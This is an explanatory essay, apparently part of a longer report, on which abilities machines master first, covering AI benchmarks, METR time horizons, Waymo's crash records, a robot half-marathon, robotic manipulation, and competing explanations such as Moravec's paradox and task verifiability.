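Chess and mathematics became tests for machines because people admired those who were good at them. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, instead published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, that were easy for most people but very hard for the machines of the time. He expected that machines could not solve them with stored knowledge alone, so the puzzles would measure the ability to learn something new.

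Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background. In the second grid, every black cell enclosed by the green lines has turned yellow, and the other black cells stay black. Green cells that touch only at their corners still form an enclosure. The puzzle doesn't state that enclosure matters, and the rule could have depended on the length or position of the lines, but most people soon work it out.

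The bet held for about five years, until an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% on the original test in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, released a harder second version in March 2025. The leading models scored below 5% on it, although each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85% on the second version.

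Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best score of any leading model at the time was 0.5%, according to the foundation's own paper. In the foundation's later results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September.

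Astra's two scores, both from the same day, differ because they came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and manages its access to its earlier moves. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies on equal terms, so this score is better for ranking Astra against other models. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. It is fair to use that score to date when a machine could do the task, since people also do better when they can take notes.

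Chollet's selection method makes these tests poor evidence about which abilities machines will master last. A test built from tasks that current machines fail will have low initial scores, whether machines master those tasks in six months or sixty years. Once the test is famous, developers also have a reason to work on it. The foundation expected each new version to be hard for machines, and each was, but version 3 stayed hard for only about six months.

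### Science and the design of AI

Unlike most sciences, mathematics needs no laboratory. AI research rarely needs one either, because most of its experiments run on computers. AI research also matters more to the ordering than any other science, because Tegmark's critical sea level is the point at which machines can design AI.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, so the models could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did similarly on one of the questions. The experiment covered only two cases, and the original authors may have favoured their own way of answering, but it suggests that the agents could run experiments but lacked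 judgement about what makes a result convincing.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated from internal data that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and because it sells AI, it has an interest in the result. The growth would still be large if the true share were half as high, but by Anthropic's estimate people still lead nearly three-quarters of the work.

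Success in mathematics may not predict success elsewhere. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. We can tell whether one ability is ahead of another only by measuring both on the same scale.

### Human working time as a scale

METR's time horizons offer one such scale. To calculate one, METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its results. If h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

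1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, which is close to the best results of early 2026. Then b is about 2/3, and the model's chance of completing a 96-hour task is 20%. It would also fail one in five of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which few skilled people would do.

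METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later issued a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos at "at least 16 hours". It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's method works because tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for the models. The tasks are mostly software engineering and similar computer work. Within one kind of work, then, how hard a task is for people is a fairly good guide to how hard it is for machines, which limits how far Moravec's paradox extends.

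The time a task takes people does not reliably predict how hard it is for machines when the tasks come from different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared several kinds. The leading models could handle science questions, contest mathematics and contest programming problems that take people about an hour or more. When the models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the tasks they could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter. These lengths would have been about the same if machine ability were level across fields, like flat water in Moravec's metaphor, and human time measured a task's difficulty.

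The comparison still favours tasks with a clear goal and automatic scoring. Much of a manager's or teacher's work has neither, so it does not appear on METR's charts. Its absence does not mean that machines have a short time horizon on that work.

### The OECD's levels

The OECD indicators cover a wider range of abilities, each on a five-level scale whose top level is close to the full human ability. The ratings below are based largely on systems from the time of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

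| Domain | Level of AI | Example from the next level up |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Dialogue that depends on context and broad knowledge |
| Social interaction | 2 | Managing simple group dynamics |
| Creativity | Up to 3 | A wedding speech that is funny, personal and appropriate |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 | Doing paperwork and noticing which attachments are missing |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Household tasks or supporting elderly people |
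| Vision | 3 | Recognising and tracking things for a robot doing varied kitchen work |

Problem solving is not in the table because the OECD gives it no single level. Planning programs are at level 2 and beat people at well-defined tasks such as logistics. Language models can take in a problem stated in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but the problems they solve reliably are mostly at level 1. The results in mathematics have made that judgement at least partly out of date.

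Taken at face value, the ratings put creativity ahead of social interaction, contrary to the orderings that placed the two together at the top. But a different team of specialists wrote each scale, so level 3 in creativity and level 3 in vision may not be equally difficult. The evidence also varies. The vision team examined 120 applications and found only three at level 4, whereas the creativity team had no comprehensive tests and relied on examples. That team credits AI systems with surprising outputs at level 3, yet writes that most generative systems struggle to surprise.

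The metacognition team tried something closer to a common measure. It estimated how much self-monitoring and critical thinking each question in three existing tests demands, without considering how well people or machines answer it, and then compared the estimates with the models' results. The team acknowledges that it is hard to separate a question's demands from its overall difficulty, but the approach could eventually place quite different tasks on one scale.

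Each scale also implies an order in which machines will gain abilities. The scale for knowledge, learning and memory puts household tasks at level 4 and scientific research at level 5, on the grounds that research needs more flexible thinking. A system that learned in the way the scale describes would be able to do household tasks before it could do research. The systems that proved new theorems in 2026 did not learn to do household tasks first.

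## Robots and driverless cars in use

Household tasks consist largely of moving about and handling things. Moravec placed both abilities, as locomotion and hand-eye coordination, among the last that machines would master, and gave no reason to expect one before the other. Machines have since progressed further in moving about. By late 2026, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers and a two-legged robot had run a half-marathon faster than any person, but Google said its newest robots still fell short of human dexterity.

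### From the desert to paid taxis

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best one covered less than eight miles. Five vehicles completed a similar course the following year. But a desert track has no oncoming traffic, so finishing it did not show that a computer could turn left across traffic, which Levy and Murnane had doubted.

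Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project. It opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). By October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities and planned to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*).

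In 2023 Frey and Osborne expected automation to stay mainly in structured places such as warehouses. Waymo was already driving the public around two cities when they wrote, so their forecast implied that such services would not spread far. They were wrong about driving, as Waymo has since spread to Los Angeles, where its cars share unmodified streets with cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers.

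Their other argument, that the public would not tolerate mistakes, has held up better. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that shut down whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Waymo's rival Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

### Crash records

The peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than that of human drivers in any of the eleven crash types studied. The biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes that injured someone was 96% lower.

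Teoh and colleagues, at a safety institute funded by American car insurers, made an independent count. Their main difficulty was that companies had to report every scrape to the government, while human drivers often report nothing. They therefore read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes in their sample met this test, even counting the doubtful cases.

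On that basis, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 |

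The Austin figure rests on two crashes, too few to draw much of a conclusion about that city. More generally, the two groups may not have driven on similar roads. Teoh and colleagues left out freeways, which driverless Waymo cars did not use at the time, but they could not adjust for speed limits. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so a car that beats it is not necessarily as safe as a careful driver.

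Injury figures also make driverless cars look safer than they are because many of the cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the driverless share to 44%, which removes about two-fifths of the gap.

Waymo's latest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles in five cities. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 82% lower. Waymo compiled these numbers itself, but Teoh and colleagues had found an 81% reduction in injury crashes with a different method and a much smaller sample.

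Jang's study of crashes bears on the old example of the left turn. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. A language model sorted the crash reports into types, with some mistakes, and in some of these crashes the other vehicle was the one turning. Still, together with the drop in intersection crashes, the result makes it very unlikely that turning across traffic is a special weakness of driverless cars.

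### The limits of the service

Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has approved. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in over 860 square kilometres around San Francisco, but only about 100 in 130 square kilometres of Dallas (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The areas are growing quickly. In October 2026, Waymo was adding about 650 square kilometres across five regions (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

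People also help remotely by advising the software in confusing situations, though Waymo says they do not control the car. According to Waymo (2026), about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That is far too few to drive the fleet, but it doesn't show how often the cars would get stuck without them.

The safety of the arrangement is disputed. Seven companies questioned by the American senator Ed Markey all claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office (2026) says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

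Weather has been the most visible limit on driverless cars. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road. According to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026), the company recalled all 3,791 of its cars, tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix. A month later another empty car got stuck in a flood in Atlanta, despite a software patch. The Next Web reports that Waymo then paused service in five cities, and that it also suspended freeway rides in four because of trouble with construction zones.

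Frey and Osborne's claim holds in a weaker form for driverless cars. Engineers did not have to simplify the streets, but Waymo keeps its cars away from places and conditions they handle badly. Human taxi drivers also refuse some trips, but they seldom avoid a whole city for weeks.

### Running

The 2016 survey asked when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets. Nobody seems to have staged that exact contest, but Beijing has held two half-marathons for humanoid robots alongside a race for people. The winning robot in the first, held in 2025, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Nearly 20 teams took part, but only six robots finished, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing* (2026).

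A year later the winner, a robot called Lightning from the Chinese phone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human world record of 57:20. PBS (2026) reports that its designers gave it legs about 95 cm long and a liquid-cooling system. The course covered the full 21.0975 km and included more than ten types of terrain, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026).

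Lightning steered itself, but it hit a barricade and fell in the final sprint, and staff had to adjust it before it could finish, according to China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* (2026). A remotely controlled robot of the same type finished sooner, in 48:19. The rules multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to about 57:59, according to Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (2026). A summary by Caixin Global (2026) says 40% of the robots ran autonomously, so most still relied on a human operator.

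Lightning averaged 11 minutes and 57 seconds per 5 km over more than four times that distance. Joshua Cheptegei took 12:35 when he set a world record for 5,000 metres in 2020, on a track and without having to save energy for another 16 km. By the survey's standard of feasibility, machines have met the criterion, though a strict judge might require a race without any help. The fall came near the end of a much longer run, and the robot averaged about 38 seconds less than Cheptegei's time for each 5 km.

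In 2016, the median respondent gave this task an even chance of being achieved within ten years. The race took place nine years and eleven months after the survey opened, so the forecast was very close.

Honor built Lightning to run fast along a known course, so its performance is not evidence that machines have mastered locomotion in general. People run slowly compared with many animals, but a toddler can cross a room full of toys and climb on to a sofa and down again without anyone having prepared the route.

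### Handling objects

A car's software has to make sense of a complicated scene, but its output is little more than steering, braking and acceleration. A robotic hand may have more than twenty joints to control, and it has to touch things where a car has to avoid them. Most recent attempts to control such hands use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and puts out motor commands. In outline, engineers build one as follows:

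1. A person operates a robot by remote control and does a task many times. The engineers record what the cameras see, the instruction and the commands sent to the motors.
2. They train the model to produce the recorded commands from the images and the instruction. If the person turned a joint by 5 degrees and the model's output is 3, a common penalty is the squared difference, 4. Training then works as it does for a language model, with this penalty added up over all joints and moments.
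3. In use, the model receives fresh images as the robot moves and puts out the next short series of commands, so it can correct itself when an object slips.

Engineers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, so it has some information about what a watering can is before anyone demonstrates how to lift one. Learning from demonstrations avoids Polanyi's paradox, because the demonstrator never has to explain how to tie a knot. The drawback is that people have to make the demonstrations, since the web contains plenty of text but hardly any motor commands.

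Google DeepMind released one of the most ambitious of these systems in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes two models that work together. One plans the steps of a job and tracks progress, and the other turns each step into movement. Google's earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, but the new system controls the whole robot. Asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid called Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. It also tied knots and sealed a plastic bag, using a five-fingered hand that can move in 22 independent ways.

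A smaller version of the model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. This probably matters more than the knots, because engineers have usually had to start again with each new robot.

Parada's announcement gives no success rates, number of attempts or completion times to compare with a person's. Parada acknowledges that the robots need to move faster and that Google is still working towards human-level dexterity. The missing success rates matter because a company chooses which attempts to show. One success is enough for a video, and a robot that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

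Long tasks also require much higher reliability than short ones. Google says its planner can handle jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If a job takes 300 decisions and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without an error in about 5% of attempts. At 99.9%, it will do so in about 74%. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again will succeed more often, and Google says its system can do this, but every retry takes time.

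Speed also makes laundry hard to judge. The survey's criterion was to fold it as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley folded 50 unfamiliar towels without a failure, but it took almost 25 minutes over each. A video of a neatly folded shirt is therefore not enough to show that a robot meets the criterion. Since Google does not yet claim human speed or precision for its robots, the cautious verdict is that machines have still not met it, about five years after the date the median respondent gave.

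The researchers therefore put the two robot tasks in the wrong order, expecting laundry years before the race. If machines have met both mathematical criteria, and the race criterion since 2023, but not the laundry criterion, then 25 of the 42 usable pairs among the survey's twelve tasks were in the predicted order, a concordance of 0.60, which is only slightly better than chance.

### Why paid work comes later

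The evidence about these abilities comes from demonstrations of Google's robots, a trial in the Beijing race, and paid work by Waymo's taxis. In the demonstrations, Google decides what people see. In the race, more than a hundred teams were timed on the same course, and their failures were public. Waymo has to deal with whatever happens on the road each day.

Few machines move quickly from demonstration to general use. There is little demand for a robot that can run a half-marathon, so Honor hopes to use parts of the design elsewhere, and one of its engineers told PBS that the cooling system might be useful in industry. Google is giving only early partners access to the model that controls its robots. Only selected testers can use the smaller version, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026).

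Safety measures can also make a robot less useful. Google's planner can stop a robot when a person comes too close. This is sensible in a factory, where people can stay out of the way, but a robot helping to cook in a small family kitchen might be stopped much of the time.

Driverless taxis are still few in number partly because of the cost of the cars. A company can offer a better language model to millions of people on the day it is ready, but Waymo has to buy, equip and maintain every car. In February 2026 its 3,000 cars were giving about 400,000 rides a week, or 19 a day each. At that rate, replacing a large city's taxis would take thousands more cars. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October to expand.

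### What only use can reveal

Some failures, such as fatal crashes, are too rare to measure in tests. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as the human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of none. To be 95% confident that the cars had a lower rate of fatal crashes, researchers would need about 136 million miles without one. A test track could not supply that many miles, but Waymo's cars now drive about 50 million every quarter.

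The flood in San Antonio showed that many driverless cars can fail in the same way at once. Waymo's cars share their software, and regulators estimated that all 3,791 had the same defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. When one person drives into deep water, that is little evidence that other drivers would do the same. A fleet's average crash rate can look excellent until a storm exposes hundreds of cars to the same problem. But a successful repair also reaches every car, which training can't do for human drivers.

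Putting machines to use also reveals work and waste that nobody thought to include in the task. Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, but its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Jang counted 791 crashes involving automated vehicles in which only the automated one had to be towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. The automated vehicles had usually been hit while standing still, so worse damage probably doesn't explain the difference. A driverless car that cannot restart its software has to wait for a tow truck, even if the damage is so minor that a person could drive it home.

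## Competing explanations of what makes a task hard for a machine

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations of why machines can prove new theorems but still struggle with laundry. The explanations are based on how long ago the human ability evolved, whether the task follows formal rules, how long a person has to think about it, how many examples there are to learn from, and how easily a computer can check the result. They imply conflicting orders in which machines will master the remaining tasks.

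### Evolutionary age

Moravec gave the evolutionary explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He writes, in a passage quoted in the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), that the parts of the brain responsible for sensing and moving hold "a billion years of experience" about the world and how to survive in it. He calls reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and says abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Seeing and walking feel easy because evolution has made us extremely good at them, so they are harder for a machine to match than reasoning, which feels hard because we are bad at it.

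Moravec's estimates of computing power express the same idea in numbers. From the retina, he estimated that a machine would need about 100 million MIPS to match a whole brain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with 3 million, so on these figures Kasparov's brain was about a thirtieth as efficient at chess as it was at seeing. By his estimate, the brain is far less efficient still at arithmetic, since a few hundred neurons rewired for calculation could do in milliseconds what takes a person minutes.

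The chess figure supports the retina estimate less than it appears to, because nobody measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got one-thirtieth by dividing one number by the other, found it plausible, and treated that as confirming the estimate. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he concedes that his total allows only about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate one. The estimate holds only if efficient programs can imitate neurons in groups of about a thousand.

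Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, compared calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. A clerk adding up figures has to shut out the noise down the hall, the feel of the chair and worries about the family, while an adding machine has no such distractions. The alertness that makes the clerk distractible also kept our ancestors alive. Moravec also wrote that "true creative work" owes more to upwellings from the deep than to explicit procedure. This added to the evolutionary argument a reason to expect machines to master art late, which his 1998 landscape had lacked.

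Moravec expected reasoning programs to lack comprehensive verbal common sense for decades. He thought robots would advance first, their minds progressing from the level of a lizard to that of a mammal, a small primate and finally a person. The slow progress on laundry fits his explanation, but fluent chatbots arrived long before useful household robots. He was partly right about the method, though it worked first on text. Language models weigh huge numbers of possibilities, as he said perception programs do, and nobody writes rules of reasoning for them.

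### Where the brain has better algorithms

In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil reworks the explanation by considering what evolution could have optimised. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take roughly 100 terabytes to record, while the human genome holds only hundreds of megabytes. The genome therefore cannot specify each connection. Evolution can only have shaped the brain's general structure and its way of learning, and each person learns the rest in a lifetime.

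Erdil then compares that learning with the training of an AI system. He estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, which comes to 10^23 to 10^25 operations over the first 30 years of life, or about a billion seconds. The leading AI systems already use at least as much computing and far more data. He therefore concludes that where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms, and that it should have them for skills that are both evolutionarily old and valuable for survival.

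On this reasoning, Erdil expected machines to take over some work earlier than the rest:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- novels, music and digital art
- much of senior management, though he thought people would keep the posts for social and legal reasons

He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to resist automation for longer because it requires dexterity. He did not count teachers or pharmacists as protected just because they work in person.

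Erdil and Moravec both start from evolution but differ on creative work. Moravec stressed the ancient processes that an artist draws on, while Erdil stressed that novels are recent and have little effect on how many children people have. The theory does not establish which of these matters more.

Erdil also proposed estimating how far evolution has optimised a skill by comparing the best people with the median person after equal training. A large gap suggests little optimisation and early automation. Some mathematicians might be ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that people in general are bad at chess, and that the world's best player seems good only in comparison with other people.

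His forecast for mathematics has done well, since he made it before any machine reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Driving fits the proxy badly. Most adults can learn to drive and differ little in how well they handle ordinary traffic, so by that measure machines should have mastered it late. His treatment of communication also looks ad hoc. Communication is an old skill, yet computers are very good at it, which he explains by saying that being good at it brings little advantage when the rest of the species is bad at it.

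Perception is still hard for machines, as both versions predict. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a drawing. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved nine. Claude Fable 5 solved three, although it did well on tests of reasoning and coding. GPT-6 Astra came out later and may do better.

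### Formal and informal tasks

In 1972, sixteen years before *Mind Children*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus noticed that computers were best at the supposedly higher faculties and worst at abilities we share with animals, such as recognising patterns. He explained this in terms of rules rather than evolution, and divided intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | How much a computer could do, in his view |
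|---|---|---|
| Associative | Trial-and-error mazes, word-by-word translation | All |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, proofs by a mechanical procedure | All |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs that need intuition | Part |
| Non-formal | Riddles, good translation, recognising varied patterns | None |

Non-formal tasks depend on context, and Dreyfus argued that a computer could never determine the context. A knife means different things in a kitchen, an operating theatre and a fight. A program needs a rule to tell which setting it is in, but the features that identify a setting are ambiguous until the program has identified a wider setting, which raises the same problem again, without end. People avoid this regress, he thought, because they always start from within a situation.

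Dreyfus had published an earlier version of the argument in the 1960s. Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) with what he called "A Budget of Fallacies". He headed one section "Computers Can't Play Chess" and the next "Nor Can Dreyfus". He also separated Dreyfus's empirical claims from those meant to hold in principle, and the two kinds have held up very differently.

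The four areas hold up well for programs that follow hand-written rules. Such programs mastered noughts and crosses before chess, and they never translated well. But Dreyfus called the fourth area unprogrammable in principle by any technique then conceivable, and digital computers now translate, solve riddles and recognise faces. They learn from examples, so nobody has to write rules for these tasks. Dreyfus had briefly considered a "child" computer that learned gradually, and said that psychologists knew too little to judge whether it could work.

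Dreyfus's ordering has also turned out to be wrong. Machines could recognise varied objects in photographs years before they could prove hard theorems, although he classed recognising such objects as impossible for machines and proving such theorems as only difficult.

### A second of thought

Andrew Ng, who then led AI at the Chinese search company Baidu, offered executives a much simpler test. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) wrote that AI could probably handle, now or soon, any mental task that takes most people "less than one second of thought". His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. AI systems at the time learned to turn an input directly into a simple response, and the judgements people make in an instant are likely to be of that kind.

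Ng's rule covers tasks that take a person less than a second of thought, and he did not say that longer ones were out of reach. The rule becomes an ordering only if one adds that tasks needing longer thought are automated later. That ordering is wrong about chess, because players think for minutes about a move, yet a computer had beaten the world champion 19 years before Ng stated the rule. It also fits laundry badly, because a person chooses where to grip a sleeve in well under a second, yet the task has been hard to automate.

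METR's time horizons keep what was right in the rule but let the time limit change. However, the time a task takes people only roughly predicts how hard it is for a machine when the task also involves looking at a screen and clicking. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorts computer tasks by how long they take people. AI agents found 76.3% of the tasks over two hours hard, compared with 44.4% of those under half an hour, but they found only 11.1% of the short tasks easy.

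### The supply of examples

Ng said his rule held only if the software had huge amounts of data. A photo-tagging program might need hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser tens of thousands of hours of audio. He thought competitors could copy one another's software within a year or two but would struggle to get the data.

Under the data explanation, machines first master the tasks that people have recorded most, because a model that learns by matching examples has little to go on without them. According to *Large language models are general but not that general*, a letter from the education company deeplearning.ai, language models have broad abilities because they were trained on the public web, and progress became harder once developers had used nearly all of it.

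Records of a robot's motor commands are scarce compared with text, photographs and computer code. Suppose a language model trains on ten trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 million hours to get through them. A company employing 10,000 people to operate robots for 2,000 hours a year each would need about 33 years to record that many hours of movement. An hour of movement may teach a model more or less than an hour of reading, so this comparison shows only the rough scale of the problem.

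The weaknesses of current robots fit the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that vision-language-action models still struggle with unusually shaped objects and unexpected events, which a limited set of demonstrations is most likely to miss.

The supply of examples can grow, though. Waymo collected its own driving data over many years, so "scarce" may only mean that nobody has yet paid to collect the data. Deep Blue relied more on search and its builders' tuning than on learning from recorded games. Research mathematics is a more serious problem for this explanation. Epoch AI's essay named the lack of abundant, high-quality data as the one obstacle to automating it, and machines got past that obstacle in 2026, so they must have had something besides examples to learn from.

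### Answers that a computer can check

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that the best guide to whether a computer can take over a job is now whether a computer can verify the result. In the 1980s, the best guide was whether somebody could specify the job as a procedure. Karpathy says a model can practise a task if it can restart after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward. He expected models to improve quickly at mathematics and code, and more slowly at creative and strategic tasks.

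Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) states the idea as a law, that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". By verifiable, Wei, an AI researcher, means that:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes a few seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the check closely tracks real quality
- solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed

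A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. An essay can take longer to check than to write, because somebody has to look up every fact in it. The gap is wider for a new diet, which is easy to propose but takes years to test. People can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or tests for a program.

By Karpathy's account in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, developers made practice on checkable answers a major stage of training in 2025, after learning from text, from example answers and from human ratings. A simple version works as follows:

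1. Engineers collect problems that come with an answer key or an automatic test.
2. The model makes several attempts at one problem, say 16, and writes out its working each time.
3. A program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose four are right, so the average is 0.25.
4. The training program subtracts the average from each score. The right attempts get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
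5. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less so, then moves on to the next problem.

Nobody shows the model how to reach the answer. Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), says that models trained this way learn by themselves to break a problem into intermediate calculations and go back over their work. This explains how they could become good at mathematics they had seen few examples of.

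The method gives no signal when every attempt fails, because no score differs from the average. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. Being able to check answers is therefore not enough to train a model to find them. For thousands of known problems, called NP-complete, a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known program can always find one quickly. One example is planning a delivery route below a given length. Wei's law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, but its claim that ease of training is "proportional" to ease of checking is too strong for problems like these.

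How quickly a machine can repeat a task matters as much as whether the result can be checked. A camera could probably judge whether a shirt is neatly folded, but a robot that folds one shirt a minute makes only 1,440 attempts a day, and something has to crumple the shirt again after each one. Wei argues that progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because digital attempts can be repeated faster.

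A general method of checking models' answers would change the order in which machines master abilities. In the summer of 2025, rumours circulated that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would allow training based on such checks in every field, but The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that nothing concrete had followed. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

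### Narayanan's objection

All five explanations assume there is a pattern to explain. Narayanan doubts the one that Moravec's paradox describes. He writes that nobody ever tested the paradox and that it cannot predict which problems will be hard for AI. In his view, it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on.

He sorts tasks into four groups, according to whether they are easy or hard for people and for machines. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, because those tasks are dull. They mostly ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because they make no progress on them. Anyone who looks only at the remaining tasks will find that the ones that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

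An invented example shows the size of the effect. The scores run from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for machines | Interesting to researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell day from night in a photograph | 1 | 2 | No |
| Count to a thousand | 2 | 1 | No |
| Clear the table after a party | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Tie a child's shoelaces | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Memorise a telephone directory | 8 | 1 | Yes |
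| Multiply ten-digit numbers | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Decipher a lost script from ten inscriptions | 8 | 9 | No |
| Forecast next year's share prices | 9 | 8 | No |

The correlation between the two columns of scores is exactly zero across all eight tasks. Across the four interesting ones it is −0.96, close to the minimum of −1. The paradox appears in the data because somebody chose to look at those four tasks.

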